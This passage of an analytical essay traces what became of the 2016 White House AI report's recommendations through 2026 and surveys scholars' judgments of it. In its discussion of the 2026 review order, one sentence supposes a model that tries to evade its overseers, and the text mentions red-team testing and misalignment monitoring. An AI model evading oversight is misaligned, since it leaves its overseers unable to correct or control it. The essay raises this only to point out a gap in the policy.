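Crash reports fill only part of the gap that the subcommittee described. Showing that a vehicle is safer than a human driver requires a crash rate, which can't be calculated without the number of miles driven. NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report mileage, and the agency warns against using the reports to compare companies, since a company with many crashes may just have many cars.

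At the end of 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration finished rules that allow routine flights of small drones at night and over people, subject to conditions. This fits Recommendation 9, but the agency had announced its plan for these rules before the report came out.

### Decisions about individuals

In March 2024 OMB gave Recommendation 16 much stronger backing than the report could, by setting requirements for agencies' use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test the AI under realistic conditions and look for discrimination before using it. They also had to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and how to appeal. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not comply by 1 December 2024, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. OMB based these rules on recent laws and on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

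Trump's OMB replaced the Biden administration's rules for federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. The new memorandum classes the most consequential uses as "high-impact AI" and still requires testing before use, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies got another year to comply. They must still consider civil rights in the assessment, but OMB dropped the separate duty to find and reduce unfair differences between groups. The subcommittee had asked in 2016 for evidence of "efficacy and fairness", and the new memorandum largely keeps the requirement on efficacy but weakens the one on fairness.

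### Workforce, diplomacy and weapons

In December 2018, one of the committees named in Recommendation 14 published a five-year plan for science and technology education. Greater diversity was one of its three goals, but the plan was not the AI workforce study the subcommittee had asked for. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end their diversity programs. His *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 covers worker training at length but calls for removing references to diversity from federal guidance on AI. It also directs the Department of Labor to study how AI affects jobs. This was the subject of Recommendation 15, and Mnuchin had said such effects were at least 50 years away.

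Successive governments engaged with other countries on AI, as Recommendations 20 and 21 asked. The first Trump administration endorsed the AI principles of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development in 2019, and Biden's brought together an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. No administration published a strategy for this work until the *AI Action Plan*, which devotes one of its three parts to diplomacy and security. That part mainly aims to sell American AI to allies and keep advanced chips from rivals, and Trump signed an order on AI exports the day the plan was released. The subcommittee had mostly wanted countries to exchange information and do research together.

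The subcommittee reported in 2016 that agencies were in active talks about a single policy on autonomous weapons, but they never published one. The Department of Defense reissued its own directive, 3000.09, in January 2023. As in the 2012 version, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive binds only that department. A national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 also covered intelligence agencies, but it dealt with AI in general and was not a weapons policy.

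### From milestones to model reviews

The subcommittee appears never to have published a report on the milestones covered by Recommendation 10. It may have briefed officials in private, and under the recommendation it only had to "consider" informing the public. It left no public record of how the government's view of General AI changed as language models improved.

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), came eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of tests in which experts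 tried to make it do harm.

These reports were compulsory and concerned particular models, while Recommendation 12 called for voluntary updates on "general progress." The recommendation was broader in one way, though, because it also covered how likely companies were to reach a milestone soon. The order required companies to report what they were building and what their tests had found, which gives less warning of what might come next.

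Biden's government also created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he issued Order 14179, which told agencies to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as ending an "attempt to paralyze this industry."

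The institute survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. Its work resembles the monitoring that the subcommittee had in mind, except that the center also tests models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that could be used for good or harm, which the center developed with the company Scale AI. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered correctly about half the time. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST had also started a broader testing program in July, which grades models on data reserved for the purpose.

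By then Trump had set up a review of his own. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. Officials develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
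2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

President Trump's executive order on government review of AI models rules out using its provisions to create a compulsory license. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears for American competitiveness and cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

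The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order this administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That is more accurate than calling it the first federal framework for reviewing such models, as some descriptions do, given the agreements of August 2024. The order doesn't mention the 2016 report, but its focus on cybersecurity brings it closer to Recommendation 22, which asked agencies to plan for the effects of AI on cybersecurity. It also creates a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, a job that the subcommittee had hoped AI would help with.

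Because the order focuses on hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tried to evade its overseers, would not count as a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. The order also doesn't explain what officials should do if they find a serious danger and the developer wants to go ahead.

A second agreement covers more risks but gives the government a smaller role. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord on safety. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies training frontier models should monitor them for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for misalignment. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee should then check that the controls work. Trump called the accord morally binding,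 but it creates no legal duty.

The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers whatever American law already defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), so it includes the photo-labeling programs of 2016. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to propose a definition to Congress. Officials no longer have a separate word for the danger that the 2016 committee set aside, which makes it harder for them to discuss.

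It is unclear how voluntary the June review is. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that later that month the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google had done. A company that hopes for federal contracts may find such a request hard to refuse. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

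Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the government has kept the details secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but by early November the administration had declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In 2016 the subcommittee had worried about secrecy at companies. By 2026 several companies were showing the government their models before release under terms the public could not read.

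## How reviewers and scholars have judged the report

The first reviewers wrote within ten weeks of the report's release, before agencies had much time to act on it, so they could judge how well it covered its subject but not what it achieved. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, recommended the report to anyone who wanted a balanced account of AI and the issues it raised. Bundy thought the subcommittee was wise to set aside fears of superintelligence, but found that it had avoided some hard questions or passed them to someone else.

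Bundy said the subcommittee recognized the problem of getting explanations out of machine learning but didn't discuss how to solve it. Doctors, for example, take professional responsibility for their decisions, so they can't accept a machine's diagnosis without knowing the reasoning behind it. He said the subcommittee also ignored the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google were collecting on a massive scale. He worried that AI could destroy jobs faster than society adjusts, which might cause a period of mass unemployment even if enough new jobs eventually appeared.

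Bundy's last complaint is only partly fair. He wrote that sensible public debate was impossible unless people understood that a program that plays Go superbly cannot drive a car, and that the report didn't address this. The subcommittee did explain the difference between Narrow and General AI, but it didn't propose a way to teach this to the public.

In *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb looked to the report and the research plan for lessons that other governments, such as Canada's, could use. They admired the speed of the work, which took about six months from announcement to publication. They also liked its discussion of regulation, for reasons that partly answer Bundy. They argued that if regulators require companies to explain an AI system's decisions, companies have a motive to pay for research on how to do it.

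The economists were less impressed by the research plan. Its premise was that the government should fund research that companies would neglect, but it didn't mark which of its listed topics fit that description. They admitted that this was very hard to predict. They were also puzzled that the plan's charts showed China overtaking the United States in papers on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent progress, while the text covered the trend in one sentence and didn't name China. This second criticism looks stronger in retrospect, because from 2019 the White House justified its AI policy largely by competition with other countries.

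The American Action Forum's *What's Missing From the White House's Reports on AI?* (2016) criticized officials for neglecting entrepreneurs. The Forum argued that AI was moving from universities into the market, as semiconductors had in the 1950s, and that the government could help most by clearing away old regulations. It pointed out that people had been lamenting the state of basic AI research since at least 1983. That doesn't make the complaint wrong, though, and heavy corporate spending on products is what the subcommittee's economic argument predicts. The Forum had a better case about who would drive progress, since researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

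### Three governments compared

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared the report with two others from 2016, a draft by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee and a report by the British House of Commons science and technology committee. They asked what kind of society each report described, who was supposed to bring it about, and what was missing.

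| Report | Main concern | Who should lead | What Cath and colleagues found missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Innovation and economic growth | Government with private industry | Specific methods for making AI transparent |
| European Parliament | Robots and legal liability | The European Commission and a new agency for robotics and AI | AI that has no robot body; transparency as a guiding principle |
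| House of Commons | Britain's readiness and competitive position | Government and a standing commission at the Alan Turing Institute | A plan for carrying out the recommendations |

They praised the White House for consulting experts and the public, for wanting a more diverse AI workforce, and for being alone in backing its recommendations with a detailed research strategy. They also approved of the later report on jobs, though they wanted more of its proposals to deal specifically with AI. They called the British idea of a standing commission excellent, and all five had posts at the Turing Institute, which would have hosted the commission.

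Their main criticism was that nobody had offered an overall political vision. They feared that without one, companies, which voters cannot hold to account, would decide what a good society with AI looks like. They thought the White House relied on free-market ideas without clearly saying so. They also saw a risk that governments would use ethics training to shift responsibility for ethical behavior onto companies and citizens.

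Cath and colleagues acknowledge that none of the reports may have aimed to provide such a vision. This is a strong reply to the criticism. The subcommittee's officials had five months to write and worked for a president about to leave office, so they were poorly placed to settle what a good society is. The alternative Cath and colleagues suggest, an independent international council and a guiding principle of human dignity, also leaves most of that question open.

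The critics' narrower objections don't depend on the report's purpose. The subcommittee hoped that transparency would help make AI fair and accountable, but it recommended no way to achieve transparency beyond voluntary standards and further research. It also wanted unbiased data but didn't say who would have the authority to declare a data set unbiased. Part of the difficulty, according to the research plan, was that techniques with built-in explanations, such as decision trees, were generally less accurate than opaque ones. The subcommittee therefore had no ready solution to recommend, but it could have discussed when an agency should accept lower accuracy to get an explanation.

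Cath and colleagues objected that an autonomous weapons policy consistent with existing humanitarian law would not be enough. Their argument here is weaker because it mostly concerns cyber conflict, where they say Cold War methods of deterrence work badly. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the laws of war are inadequate for a weapon that picks its own targets.

They also feared that under Trump the research strategy would remain "only aspirational". That was too pessimistic, since his administration updated the plan in 2019.

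### One policy, two verdicts

Two later assessments agree that the first Trump administration continued Obama's light-touch approach, but they judge it very differently. In *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) compared American policy with the European Union's and found the American approach "inadequate". Their co-authors Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had also worked on the 2017 comparison, so the 2021 assessment is not wholly independent of it.

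Thierer, a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center, wrote *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years* around the end of 2020. The essay mostly describes policy, but he clearly sympathizes with light regulation. He traces that approach to 1997, when Bill Clinton's White House said that "the private sector should lead" the development of the internet. Officials then relied on "soft law", meaning guidance, voluntary standards and other tools that courts can't enforce. If Thierer is right, the 2016 report continued a 19-year-old policy and deserves little of the credit or blame for what Trump's officials did next. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024), in *Assessing the State of AI Policy*, repeat his finding without testing it.

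The two sides disagree about how companies behave when nobody can compel them. Roberts and colleagues expect many to put their own interests first. A company can adopt superficial ethics measures, pick whichever ethical framework excuses what it has already done, or use talk of ethics to delay regulation. They cite biased facial recognition as a harm that private-sector measures had failed to prevent. Thierer worries more that Congress moves too slowly to keep up with technology, and he thinks soft law will probably fill the gap.

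Thierer also disagrees with Roberts and colleagues about checks before release. He doubts that European proposals for advance approval can work for software that developers change constantly, because each substantial update could require a new assessment. Roberts and colleagues admit that Europe may regulate too much, and that light regulation may be acceptable on purely economic grounds. But they give more weight to people's rights and think clear rules can encourage useful inventions. They also cite experts, including former advisers to the Obama administration, who doubt that limiting regulation is the best way to encourage innovation.

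Both sides rely on historical comparisons that don't fully support their conclusions. Thierer cites the internet, which flourished under light regulation but might also have flourished under somewhat more. He himself lists privacy, child safety and discrimination among the problems that now lead people to call for new laws. Roberts and colleagues compare AI with credit agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and with aviation before the Boeing 737 crashes. But aircraft already needed government approval before carrying passengers, so the crashes are evidence that a regulator can rely too much on a manufacturer, which is a problem for advance approval as well as for soft law.

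Thierer also quotes a part of Obama's *Wired* interview in which the president's view is closer to that of the critics. Obama said that as a technology matures, the aim is not always to force it into "the square peg that exists". Cath and colleagues used almost the same image to criticize the report, which they said fitted round pegs into square holes. Obama expected to need more regulation later, so his disagreement with them was partly about timing.

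### The "Great Deception"

The harshest critics are Naqvi, who runs an AI institute, and Janakiram, who works in the semiconductor industry. In their book *At the Speed of Irrelevance* (2022), they argue that America is losing to China in AI because of its own flawed strategy, and they call OSTP the greatest barrier to American success. The fifth chapter is titled *The Great Deception of the 2016 RFI*, and in one of its subheadings they call the request for public comment a "gimmick".

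Some of their case is sound. Trump's 2019 research plan was essentially Obama's, as they say. They also quote OSTP's 2020 boast that Trump was the first president to name AI as a research priority for his administration, and that boast gives a misleading picture of what came before.

But they also claim that OSTP kept Trump from finding out about his predecessor's work. The public record makes this hard to believe. When officials asked for comments in 2018, they described the project as an update to the 2016 plan and put that plan's date in the title of the request. They repeated the description when they posted the responses (*NITRD's AI RFI Responses 2018*, 2018).

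The word "gimmick" implies that OSTP asked for comments it didn't intend to use. OSTP released the responses with the White House's *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), five weeks before the report came out, so anyone could compare the two. The subcommittee also relied on them for its best-known sentence on regulation. But it had ordered the research plan on 15 June, twelve days before the RFI appeared. This doesn't show that officials had already decided what to put in the plan.

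Naqvi and Janakiram are more convincing when they recommend separating a research plan from a national strategy. The 2016 plan had already made that distinction, stating that it set goals for federally funded research and did not set policy on the use of AI. The plan was not at fault if later officials treated it as a national strategy.

### Did China copy it?

China's government published a national AI plan in July 2017, and some American writers thought China had taken the Obama reports more seriously than Trump had. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a *Foreign Policy* op-ed from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, makes this claim most fully. It lists policies that the two governments shared, including more long-term research funding, cooperation with companies, training for AI talent and work on AI's risks.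 It adds that many specific details also match, as if the Chinese authors had worked from the American reports.

Elsa Kania, a fellow at the same think tank who helped translate the Chinese plan, went further, saying that the American documents were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy (quoted in Metz, 2018, *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*).

The dates make it less likely that the White House report prompted China's AI plan. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) reports that Chinese leaders had formally approved the drafting of a plan by July 2016, three months before the White House report, and that it built on earlier work led by the engineer Pan Yunhe. The Chinese government had also issued a robotics plan in April 2016, according to the Wilson Center (2017). The American consultation had been public since May and could have influenced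 the decision to draft a plan, but similarities between the finished documents are not evidence that it did.

Chinese officials had time to borrow from the White House report. They completed their own plan almost nine months later, on 8 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* also finds evidence that China used American AI strategy as a reference point.

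Shared goals are weak evidence of copying, however, because most governments planning for AI will want money, skilled people and some protection against its risks. The European and British reports of 2016 covered much of the same ground, and Cath and colleagues thought that these and the American report might have been independent. Rogier Creemers gives a Chinese explanation for the plan's form, calling it "a Legacy of Central Planning" in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, written with Triolo and colleagues.

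Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, compared the two countries' policies and concluded that China appeared to lag behind and imitate the United States, but they added that it was difficult to say whether the imitation was direct. Most likely, China had decided to write a plan independently of the American reports, and its drafters consulted them while writing it.

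### Judging the text and measuring the effects

Some of the report's supporters blamed its limited results on the next administration. Thomas Kalil, who had led OSTP's technology and innovation division under Obama, told the *New York Times* in 2018 that Trump's officials were going in "precisely the wrong direction". They had proposed a 15 percent cut in federal science and technology research. Michael Kratsios, then running OSTP, replied in the same article that AI had been a priority since Trump's first day and that agencies did most of the work. The report also had an admirer on the right, Pethokoukis, who urged the White House in *Trump is MIA on AI* to revive the 2016 plan and joked that nobody should tell Trump where the ideas came from.

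None of these reviewers and scholars measured what the report changed. To do that, a researcher would need some idea of what agencies would have done without it, for instance by comparing agencies that received specific tasks with similar ones that did not. The spending figures are little help because, although the Trump administration told Metz that federal AI spending had reached $3 billion in 2017, it conceded that this was not comparable with the 2015 figure.

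Min and colleagues came closest to measuring an effect. They analyzed about 713,000 AI papers from 2000 to 2019 and found that the American share of the world total stopped falling after 2017. They suggested that government attention might be part of the reason, but warned that research output follows policy by several years. A change that began in 2017 probably came too soon for the 2016 reports to have caused it.
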